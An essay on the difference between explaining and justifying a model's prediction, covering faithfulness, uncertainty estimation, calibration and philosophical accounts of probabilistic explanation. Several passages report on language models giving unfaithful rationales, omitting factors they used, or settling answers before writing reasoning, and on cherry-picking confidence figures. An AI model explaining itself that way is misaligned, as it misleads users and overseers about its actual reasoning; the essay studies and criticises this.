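# Explaining a model's prediction versus justifying it: what a faithful explanation must represent about uncertainty

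## Two meanings of "why did the model predict this?"

People who receive a prediction from a machine-learning model often want to know why the model made it. That question has two meanings. An *explanation* describes what led the model to its prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. A *justification* argues that the prediction is right, and may use reasons that had no influence on the model. The difference matters most when the model is unsure, because a justification can leave out everything that counted against the prediction.

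Automated fact-checking offers a simple example. Suppose a claim-checking model receives the claim that a certain town's population grew last year, together with four pieces of evidence. Two favour the claim: school enrolment rose, and the water company connected more homes. Two count against it: the electoral roll got shorter, and the number of bus journeys fell. The model calls the claim true with a probability of 67%, which leaves 33% for "false". Someone asks why. An explanation might run:

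> The rise in school enrolment moved the model most towards "true", and the new water connections moved it a little further. The shorter electoral roll and the fall in bus journeys moved it back towards "false", which ended with a probability of one third.

A justification might run:

> The town did grow. School enrolment rose last year and the water company connected more homes, both of which one would expect in a growing town.

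Suppose that the explanation is accurate and that the town really grew. Then every sentence in both answers is true, but the answers are about different things. If the school figure turned out to be a misprint, the justification would lose half its support. The explanation would still be correct, because the model did receive that figure and the figure did raise the probability. If instead an experiment showed that deleting the water connections left the output unchanged, the explanation would be wrong, but the justification would be as strong as before. The justification also leaves out the fact that half the evidence pointed the other way.

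The philosopher of science Carl Hempel drew the same distinction between two kinds of why-question in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks an explanation-seeking question takes a fact for granted and wants to know how it came about, such as why the planets move in ellipses or why the television equipment on the Ranger VI spacecraft failed. A reason-seeking, or epistemic, question is a request for grounds to believe a claim the listener has not yet accepted, such as that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic or that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music. Hempel thought this second kind was better phrased as "Why should it be believed that p?"

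He also held that an adequate explanation of an event always gives grounds for believing that the event occurred, because it has to show that the event was to be expected, but that grounds for belief need not explain anything. For example, measurements can give excellent reason to think that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day without showing why it does.

A good explanation of a model's prediction is not automatically a justification of it, because the two concern different facts. The explanation-seeking question is why the model put 67% on "true", while the reason-seeking question is why anyone should believe that the town grew. A complete explanation of the output gives grounds for believing that the model produced it, which nobody doubted. It bears on whether the town grew only if there is some further reason to think that the model's outputs follow the facts. According to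 *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), that reason comes from the model's record of agreement with the world, not from any feature of its internal organisation.

A person who asks "why" could mean either of these. In Bas van Fraassen's theory, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry, a why-question can be a request for causes, a justification, a purpose or a motive, depending on the context.

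Even when everyone agrees that the question is about causes, it is easy to mistake a good reason for the actual one. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point about people in an essay first published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In Davidson's example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he should signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. He had a reason to raise it, but he might have been waving to a friend. Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if the person acted because of it, and he took this "because" to be causal.

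The claim-checking model "had" the four pieces of evidence as reasons only in the sense that they were in its input. A list of inputs can't show which of them shifted the probability, or in which direction. Models are also harder to interpret than drivers. Davidson noted that explaining an action often goes together with justifying it, because citing what someone wanted and believed shows what there was to be said for the action from that person's point of view. This doesn't hold for a classifier, since an input feature can raise a label's score without being any sort of argument for that label.

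Recent writers on automated decisions use the same pair of terms. For Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts the distinction and credits Henin and Le Métayer with the argument that the two differ in kind. In law, Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) maps it onto the older contrast between the context of discovery and the context of justification, and argues that people whose credit a bank has scored need a justification as well as a technical explanation. But "acceptable" is a slightly different standard from "right". A refusal of credit may be acceptable because a valid rule requires it, even if the applicant would have repaid. A justification of a prediction such as the one about the town has to defend its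 correctness. Muralidharan and Savulescu come closer to that when they define "algorithmic justifiability" as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct.

Fact-checking researchers tend not to distinguish justifications from explanations. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses both words for the same texts within a single abstract. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) starts from the journalist's need to convince readers, then defines a good justification as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning in a readable and plausible form, whether or not the verdict is correct. A justification in this sense is largely an explanation, though it is also partly meant to persuade.

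### How a model produces an answer, and reasons for it

A classifier computes a score for each possible label, here "true" and "false", converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the label with the highest probability. It produces no reasons, so any explanation has to come from analyzing the model, for instance by deleting one piece of evidence and measuring how the probability changes. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for models that process language, describes the "why" in this work as a causal question about what factors led the model to its prediction.

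A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its prediction about the town is one or a few of these tokens. Getting a figure such as 67% from the model is a separate problem. If someone then asks why it made the prediction, the model generates its reply by the same procedure, from a text that already contains the prediction.

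A *post-hoc rationale* consists of the reasons that a model writes after its answer is fixed. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Unlike a post-hoc rationale, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the chain.

But whether an explanation comes before or after a prediction does not determine whether it is accurate. A post-hoc explanation may correctly describe what happened earlier, and Lyu and colleagues use "post-hoc" only to describe timing. A chain of thought may come before the answer without influencing it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites evidence that reasoning models often fail to mention factors they use, and that they sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning. Wang asks whether language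 models can explain human choices, but one of the warnings also applies to a model's explanation of itself. A system might have one part that predicts well and another that then writes persuasive reasons. Neither accurate predictions nor fluent reasons would then show that the reasons reflect what produced the predictions.

Not everyone regards this as a defect. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of the mechanism, and that a language model with consistent training in the subject can supply such reasons. The paper adds that people have no access to the workings of their own brains either.

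This seems fair as a remark about ordinary conversation, and such reasons may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the town grew. But they would be just as good coming from any other system or person with the same verdict. The reader can't learn from them whether this model gave any weight to the electoral roll, or how close it came to "false". The comparison with people is not very reassuring either. Wang cites research in which experimenters secretly altered the outcomes of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

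### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the two terms that researchers generally use to judge explanations of a model's prediction. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. When the model is uncertain, a faithful explanation must include the alternatives it left open and its level of confidence, along with its reasons.

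Jacovi and Goldberg thought that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful is an approximation, so they expected strict faithfulness to remain unattainable and asked when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the definitions and the graded view.

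Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' judgements measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard example is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by humans. It learns to produce the kind of explanation people give, but nothing in its training ties that explanation to what the model did.

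Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), brings in the question of whose interest plausibility serves. People explain things in order to teach, to check somebody's understanding, to assign blame, or to justify and persuade. Persuasion may well be a goal of whoever gives the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg deny that it is a goal of the person receiving one from an AI system, who wants to understand the decision process and does not want to be talked into the decision, even a correct one. This holds up, I think it is fair to say, even for

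 a reader whose only interest is the verdict. Such a reader would like to be persuaded of correct verdicts and left unpersuaded of wrong ones, and text written to persuade serves equally well for both.

An account may or may not be accurate about the model, and may or may not make a good case for the output, which gives four combinations.

Sometimes an account both explains a prediction and justifies it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) mentions a model that predicts patients' survival, with the proposed explanation that it gives higher scores to more aggressive forms of tumour. If experiments on the model confirm this, the explanation is faithful, and it is also a medical reason to take the prediction seriously. The paper rejects "a famous pathologist developed it" as an explanation. That might be some reason to trust the model, but it doesn't describe how the model works.

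A faithful explanation can also be a poor justification. In another example from that paper, a model that seems to distinguish cows from camels is actually distinguishing meadows from deserts. "It answered 'cow' because of the grass" is accurate and explains why the model failed on new pictures. But it supports the conclusion that the animal is a cow only as long as cows stay in meadows and camels in deserts.

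Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that is neither faithful nor convincing when the model is wrong. A heat-map colours the words that supposedly mattered most to the model, but this one colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would still make better decisions with the map than without it, because the coloured punctuation would look silly and make them wary. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

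The remaining combination is an unfaithful explanation that offers a plausible justification. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review whose writer found a history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. One part of a model selects words from the review, and another part classifies the review from those words alone. The first part has in effect already determined the label "negative" from the word "Iran", and replacing that word with "Hawaii" flips the prediction. Yet the word it passes on, and the one the user sees, is "disappointed". The second part did receive only that word, but as an explanation of the whole model it is badly misleading. Few readers would question it, because "disappointed" is a plausible reason for calling a review negative.

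Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An accurate explanation that exposed a bad reason would at least give the defence something to object to.

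## What a model's uncertainty is and how it is estimated

An explanation can be accurate about a model's uncertainty only if there is some fact about the model for it to match. The usual candidate is the model's *intrinsic confidence*, meaning how strongly the model favours an answer, as estimated from its probabilities, its internal states or repeated sampling. Intrinsic confidence is hard to estimate because different methods can give different figures for the same model and question.

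The methods also need different access to the model. Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but reading its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, requires a copy of the model or the cooperation of whoever runs it. The table below sorts methods by access and by how many times the model has to run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) does.

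| Estimate | Access | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on an answer, or entropy | Output probabilities | One |
| Token log-probability | Token probabilities | One |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Many, often 10 to 50 |
| Semantic entropy | Text, ideally with token probabilities, plus a way to compare meanings | Many |
| Probe | Hidden states, plus questions with known answers for training | One, once the probe exists |
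| Stated number | Text only | One |

### Probability and entropy

If the claim-checking model is a classifier, it outputs the 67% on "true" directly, so the figure needs no estimating. It can still mislead readers, because it is the chance that the town grew only if the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. It also doesn't show how the model distributed the remaining 33%. With two labels, all of it is on "false", but with more labels it could be split among the others in any way.

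The *answer distribution*, which lists the possible answers with the probability the model gives to each, fills that gap. *Entropy* condenses the distribution into a single number:

> H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy, measured in bits, is the sum of each answer's probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. It is 0 bits when the model puts all the probability on one answer and 1 bit when it splits the probability evenly between two. For the town, treating 67% and 33% as two thirds and one third, the two terms are 0.39 and 0.53. They add up to 0.92 bits, which is much closer to the value for an even split than to the value for certainty.

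Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. A model with 67% on "false" would also score 0.92 bits, so an explanation that gave only the entropy would leave out the verdict. Entropy does reflect how probability is spread across the alternatives. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with p(1 − p), which depends only on the chosen option's probability p. That measure gives 0.22 for the town. It would still give 0.22 if the model had four possible verdicts and split the remaining third equally among the other three, while the entropy would rise to about 1.45 bits.

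### Token probabilities

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for language models, because they assign probabilities to tokens rather than to claims. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) goes through the obvious ways of deriving a claim's probability from token probabilities. Suppose someone asks a language model whether the town grew, and it gives these probabilities to the next token: "True" 50%, "Correct" 10%, "False" 25%, "Incorrect" 5%, "Probably" 8%, and 2% to irrelevant words.

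The estimate of the model's confidence that the town grew depends on which answer words are counted. Counting only "True" gives 50%, but leaving out "Correct" seems arbitrary, since it means the same thing here. Adding the two gives 60%. Because the yes-words and no-words together only reach 90%, one might instead divide 60 by 90, which gives 67%. This last figure ignores "Probably", which is surely relevant, but Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability *of* the word "probably" with the probability that the word expresses. They add that rewording the question, say from "Did the town grow?" to "Is it true that the town grew?", can change all the numbers.

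Longer answers are a further problem because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and so shrinks with length. Fifty tokens at 80% each give about 0.000014. Researchers usually add up the tokens' log-probabilities, and a common remedy is to average them instead, which gives 80% per token in this example. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that averaging has had some practical success but has little theory behind it. Averaging also can't distinguish doubt about the answer from indifference about how to phrase it. A model that is certain the capital of France is Paris may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

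A variant called P(True) avoids long sentences. The user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token for "true". *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) computes P(True) by dividing the probability of "1" by the combined probability of "1" and "0". The same sort of division gave the 67% above, so Keeling and Street's objections apply to P(True) too.

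### Agreement among samples, and semantic entropy

Another approach is to run the model many times and count the answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, reduced each one to a short standard answer, and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. If 34 of 50 responses about the town reduced to "true", the estimate would be 68%.

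Small samples make this noisy. If the underlying figure is 67%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 15 points with ten. The sampling settings matter as well. The main one is *temperature*, a number T by which the system divides the model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities:

> pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σ exp(xᵢ / T)

At T = 1 the town's odds are two to one. At T = 0.5 they become four to one, so about 80% of runs would end in "true", and at T = 2 only about 59% would. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A system that kept only the most likely tokens, up to half of the total probability, would keep just "true", so every run would end in "true". Keeling and Street therefore suggest a temperature of 1 with nothing discarded, because those settings reproduce the distribution the model learned in training.

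*Semantic entropy*, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, combines sampling with the entropy formula. They sampled ten answers to a question and used a language model to check each pair for mutual implication, in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster. The probability of a cluster c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s in it, and the entropy runs over clusters instead of sentences:

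> P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all s in c
>
> SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

When token probabilities are unavailable, the fraction of samples in each cluster can be used in place of P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well as using token probabilities. In their example, the method detects that a model given identical instructions names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

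The clustering can wrongly separate answers that agree. Asked when a television company launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these in separate clusters and flagged the answer as doubtful. Every method based on sampling can also fail in the opposite way. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it on every run, so its estimated uncertainty will be low. That estimate may be right about the model, which strongly favours the wrong answer, and is misleading only if the reader assumes that answers which agree are accurate.

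### Probes and stated confidence

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict whether an answer was right, and it did worse on kinds of question that were not in its training data. Such a probe estimates whether the model is right, not how strongly the model favours its answer. Even if hidden states contain information about what is true, that information may not affect the output.

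The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. But the reply is also generated text, and it can have little relation to the other measures. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the form of the question changed how often a model expressed certainty in situations that called for uncertainty: 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

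These models are small by current standards, and the evidence on stated confidence is mixed overall. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that rank stated confidence above sampled probabilities and others that rank it below token probabilities or agreement among samples. It also shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

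### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

Even a well-measured 67% doesn't show why the model is unsure. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty arises when cases that look the same to the model turn out differently, and more examples of the same kind won't reduce it.

The uncertainty about the town could be of either kind. If the model had learned from thousands of towns with exactly this mix of evidence, and two thirds of them grew, its 33% on "false" would be aleatoric, and a million more such towns would not change it. If its training data included almost no cases where school enrolment rose while the electoral roll got shorter, its 67% would be closer to a guess. That uncertainty would be epistemic, and a few hundred relevant examples might move the 67% to 40% or 90%.

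Whether uncertainty is labeled aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available to the model. The town either grew or didn't, and a proper census would settle it. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point in saying that high aleatoric uncertainty may call for additional features that separate the classes better. It also proposes withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, on the grounds that an explanation describes the model, and a model without data in the relevant region offers little worth describing.

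One way to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on varied data and compare their predictions. If three models all predict 67%, the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If they predict 95%, 70% and 36%, the average is still 67%, but much of the uncertainty is about which model to believe. The standard calculation takes the entropy of the averaged prediction, here about 0.9 bits, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions, about 0.7 bits. The remaining 0.2 bits count as epistemic. Grünefeld and colleagues note that this decomposition has attracted criticism and that its epistemic part has no practical estimator for models the size of language models. They use an approximation based on how sensitive the probability is to small changes in the model's parameters.

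Another way to test a model's uncertainty is to give it new evidence and see how its prediction changes. Someone who has seen two of three similar towns grow and someone who has seen 670 of 1,000 grow might both put the chance that another will grow at 67%. If the next town shrinks, simple counting lowers the first person's estimate to 50% and the second's to just under 67%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies this test to language models. It concludes that a current prediction doesn't determine how the belief behind it will respond to new evidence, and that in the models it tested the response depended less on the amount of earlier evidence than on the form of that evidence and the question used to read the belief.

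### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many cases. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show the difference with a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

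Nakkiran and colleagues give a fairly good account of why language models are often calibrated without being trained to be. They start from a *base* model, which has only learned to predict text. Suppose that whenever 70% of its samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions. Training tends to find improvements that are easy to learn, and this one is easy only if the model can in effect predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

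More than 650 experiments largely confirmed the account's predictions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even small ones. Many models trained further to please users or earn rewards were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. Chains of thought also disrupted calibration on maths problems. Base models that used them were underconfident on school-level problems, because the most common answer was almost always right but only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

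Good discrimination seems harder to get. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect AUROC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for their probe. Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

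They simulated how such AUROC values affect a model that withholds its least confident answers. The simulated model is well calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.71 and gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers too. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give only 360 of the 750 answers it had right. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share falls below 5% only from an AUROC of about 0.95 upwards. The figures behind the range come largely from models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do better. Regardless of those figures, the simulation shows that a well-calibrated model's confidence in its right and wrong answers can overlap a great deal.

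A faithful explanation requires neither property. If the claim-checking model assigns 67% probability to "true", an explanation that reports 67% is accurate about the model even if such answers are right only half the time. This gives Yona and colleagues much of their optimism about faithfulness, because a model already contains the information it needs to match its words to its own confidence, while matching them to the world requires knowledge of the world. Calibration matters only when a justification cites the 67% as a reason to believe the verdict.

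### Does a language model have one degree of confidence?

All of this assumes that there is something to estimate. The assumption holds for a classifier, because the 67% is part of its output, but Keeling and Street question it for language models. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model are literally claiming that it has a *credence*, a mental state like a person's being fairly sure of something. They consider it plausible but unsettled that language models have such states. Probes find information about truth in hidden states, but a state could carry that information without being a belief, let alone a belief that comes in degrees.

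Keeling and Street also have a more practical worry, that the methods might fail even if models have credences. A stated number is only one sample from the replies the model could have given. Token probabilities apply to words rather than to claims. Agreement among samples holds up best, since sensible settings remove the obvious distortions, but Keeling and Street see no explanation of why a credence should be reflected in how often the model gives each answer.

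Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead ask whether assuming a single degree of belief helps to predict what a model does. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they made 16 requests of the model, three for a probability judgement and 13 for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then fitted one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, requiring that a higher number make the corresponding decision more likely.

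This worked well for highly capable models. A number inferred from a model's probability judgements predicted its decisions, and a number inferred from its decisions predicted its judgements, with the right ordering in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one gave no detectable improvement. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance achieved by using all the other answers. Weaker models were much less coherent. I think this resolves much of the practical worry for simple yes-or-no questions, and it suggests that the poor results for stated confidence in small models don't carry over to the best ones. It doesn't address whether models have mental states, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

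They also sampled several chains of thought for the same case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the replies depended on which chain preceded them. The test used two models, neither among the most capable, but it suggests that confidence depends partly on the particular run, so a model may not have a single level of confidence in a case. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) supports this, reporting that probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules of coherence, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that different estimators gave substantially different results for the same reasoning text.

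A writer can explain a prediction without settling this dispute by stating which estimate the explanation reports. The estimate might be an output ("Given this wording of the question, the model put 67% on 'true'") or a frequency ("In 50 fresh runs at temperature 1, 34 ended in 'true'"). Both claims can be checked, and both can be true of a system with no mental states. Keeling and Street consider a similar reading, on which talk of a model's confidence refers only to probabilities that one can elicit from it. They reject it as an account of what researchers usually mean, but a writer can still use "confidence" in that sense.

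A writer who has several estimates of a model's confidence can make a prediction look firmer by reporting the highest one, without saying anything false. Choosing the estimation method before seeing the figures, and using it for every prediction, removes most of that freedom.

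## What explaining a probability requires

Explaining why a model predicted "true" is different from explaining why it assigned that label a probability of 67%. A good explanation of the label may account for very little of the 67%.

Hempel made a similar point with a copper rod that gets longer when someone heats it and pulls on its ends at the same time. Copper rods lengthen both when heated and under tension, so the heat and the pull each explain why this one lengthened. Hempel saw neither explanation as incomplete if the fact to explain is only that the rod got longer. Explaining why it grew by a particular amount requires the rise in temperature, the force of the pull, and a law for how the two combine. "Explaining the prediction" is ambiguous in the same way as "explaining the increase in length", which Hempel warned could refer to either task.

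Suppose that the claim-checking model starts from even odds, and that each piece of evidence multiplies its odds on "true" by a fixed amount:

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds on "true" by |
|---|---|
| School enrolment rose | 6 |
| The water company connected more homes | 4/3 |
| The electoral roll got shorter | 1/2 |
| Bus journeys fell | 1/2 |

The product is 2, which means odds of two to one, or 67%. School enrolment is enough to explain the label. Without the enrolment figure the model would be at 25% and would return "false", while without the water connections it would be at 60% and would still return "true". Explaining the 67% takes more than the favourable evidence. Enrolment alone would have taken the model to 86%, and enrolment and water connections together to 89%, so someone who knew only those two pieces and their exact strengths could not work out why the model gave 67%.

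Both of Hempel's causes lengthen the rod, but the model's evidence about the town points in both directions, as if someone were heating the rod and squeezing it at the same time. Heat would then explain the lengthening only if the squeeze was too weak to cancel it. So even an explanation of the label assumes that the evidence against it was weaker, and a reader who doesn't know about that evidence can't notice the assumption. In real models, unlike in the table, the effect of one piece of evidence often depends on the others, which is why Hempel asked for a law covering the joint effect.

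### When the answer is sampled

Once a classifier has assigned "true" a probability of 67%, it is certain to answer "true". A language model that samples its answers would, given the same input, answer "true" in about two runs out of three and "false" in the rest. This makes it less obvious what explains a particular "true", since the model and the evidence would have been the same if the answer had been "false". Philosophers of science have argued about this problem since the 1960s, mostly using illnesses, coins and radioactive atoms as examples.

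Hempel, who required an explanation to show that the event was to be expected, treated explanations as arguments. When the relevant law is statistical, the argument is inductive, and he called the result an *inductive-statistical* explanation:

> The probability that a case of kind F has outcome G is r.
>
> This is a case of kind F.
>
> Therefore (with strength r) this case has outcome G.

In Hempel's main example, John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection, and the explanation is that he took penicillin and that people who take it very probably recover. Hempel counted such an argument as an explanation only if r, the probability it gives its conclusion, is "fairly close to 1", though he thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. By this standard, a fair coin's probability of one half can explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, a result with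 a probability above 95%, but not why a particular toss came up heads.

By Hempel's standard, a "true" sampled with a 67% chance probably has no explanation, and a "false" sampled with a 33% chance certainly has none. His account could still explain why between 630 and 700 of 1,000 runs ended in "true".

Hempel also noticed that high probability is not enough to explain an event. Suppose a November day in Stanford has a 95% chance of being warm and sunny, and 27 November is warm and sunny. The 95% chance seems to explain the weather. But suppose the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20% of days after a cold, rainy day are warm and sunny. If 27 November had been cold, the 20% figure would have seemed to explain the cold. Hempel found it "disquieting" that established facts could supply an explanation whichever way the weather turned out.

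His solution was the *requirement of maximal specificity*. Roughly, an explanation must use the probability for the narrowest class the case is currently known to belong to. If nothing else relevant is known about 27 November, that means using the 20%. The warm day then has no explanation in Hempel's sense, because 20% is far too low.

Maximal specificity is useful for models even without the demand for high probability. In the example, 89% is correct for a model that has read only about the school and the water company. This model also read about the electoral roll and the buses, so the 89% belongs to a different case. Hempel had once thought the requirement a rough substitute for the rule that one should use all available evidence when deciding what to believe, but in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968) he wrote that the two have different rationales.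 So even a writer who isn't trying to lead readers to the right view about the town has a reason to include the unfavourable evidence when explaining the 67%.

### The same facts behind either outcome

Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, rejected most of the demand for high probability. He thought that we can understand only the process behind a chance event, and that the explanation "is the same no matter what the outcome", namely that the process is random and follows a particular law. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that one could treat them as certain in any decision.

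Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, agreed with Jeffrey but saw no basis for the exception. He imagined a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Whatever explains why it halts on red on one spin should also explain why it halts on black on another. Under Hempel's rule, nothing could explain why the wheel halted at any particular stop, because each has a 1% chance, even though the wheel has to halt at one of them. Long answers from a language model resemble those single stops because each is improbable. Hempel's rule would not allow any explanation of the fifty-token answer mentioned earlier, which had a probability of about 0.000014.

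Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, went furthest in separating explanation from persuasion. He described a game played with two crooked pennies, used equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. Suppose a toss comes up heads and the player used the penny biased towards tails. Learning which penny was used lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%, yet Salmon held that it explains the toss. He then added a fair penny to the game. If the player used that one, the probability stays at 50%, and he thought identifying the penny still explains the result. He took an explanation to be a collection of the factors relevant to an event, whether they raise its probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, and wrote that it "is not an argument that is intended to produce conviction".

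In *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978), Salmon gave the real case of soldiers who developed leukemia after witnessing an atomic test at close range in 1957. Such a soldier's chance of getting the disease was well below 1%. Exposure to the blast still explains the leukemia, because it made the disease much more probable than it is for people in general.

Railton built his own account around the explanation of a radioactive decay. The explanation starts with a law, derived from physical theory, that gives every uranium-238 nucleus a tiny probability of decaying in a short interval. A second premise is that the nucleus in question was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus, and together the two imply that it had that probability. The explanation ends with what Railton called a parenthetic addendum, the bare statement that the nucleus did decay. He said that without the addendum, one has explained the probability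 but not the decay.

An explanation of the sampled answer about the town could follow the same plan. It would describe how the model responds to this kind of evidence, list the four pieces the model received, conclude that these led it to assign a 67% probability to "true", and add that "true" was then sampled. If "false" had been sampled instead, only the last part of the explanation would change.

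This suggests a test for telling an explanation of a sampled answer from a justification. We can replace the answer with another that the model could have given on the same input, and check how much of the account still holds. An explanation needs only one clause changed, but a justification fails, because nobody could defend "false" by pointing out that enrolment rose and more homes got water. A classifier doesn't sample its answer, but a related check is that whatever explains the 67% on "true" must also explain the 33% on "false", since the two add up to 100%.

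Someone could pass this test by inventing four balanced reasons that had no effect on the model. The test is also harder to apply when the model writes a chain of thought, because a run that ended in "false" might have contained different reasoning from the start. Once a model has written "so the town clearly grew", the probability of "true" may be close to 100%, so an explanation of that run can correctly cite that sentence as a cause of the answer. But the model sampled the sentence too, so the test then applies to the point where the reasoning could have gone either way.

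### Objections and replies

One objection is that the same facts can't explain two incompatible outcomes. If the four pieces of evidence would have been there whether the answer was "true" or "false", they don't seem to explain why it was "true". *The Epistemic and Ontic Conceptions of Scientific Explanation* (Taylor, 2017) describes two replies. Salmon regarded the principle behind the objection as a leftover from determinism, the view that the same circumstances always lead to the same result. Christopher Hitchcock discussed a student who watches a photon pass through a polarizer. She knows all the relevant facts and the probability that follows from them, but still asks why the photon passed through rather than being absorbed. According to Hitchcock, there is no further information to give her.

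A sceptic may answer that the photon's passage then has no explanation and only its probability does. This disagreement matters little for explaining models. If the sceptic is right, only the model's probability is left to explain, and that takes the same reasons for and against. On Hitchcock's view, any further reason about the town for why this run came out "true" is made up.

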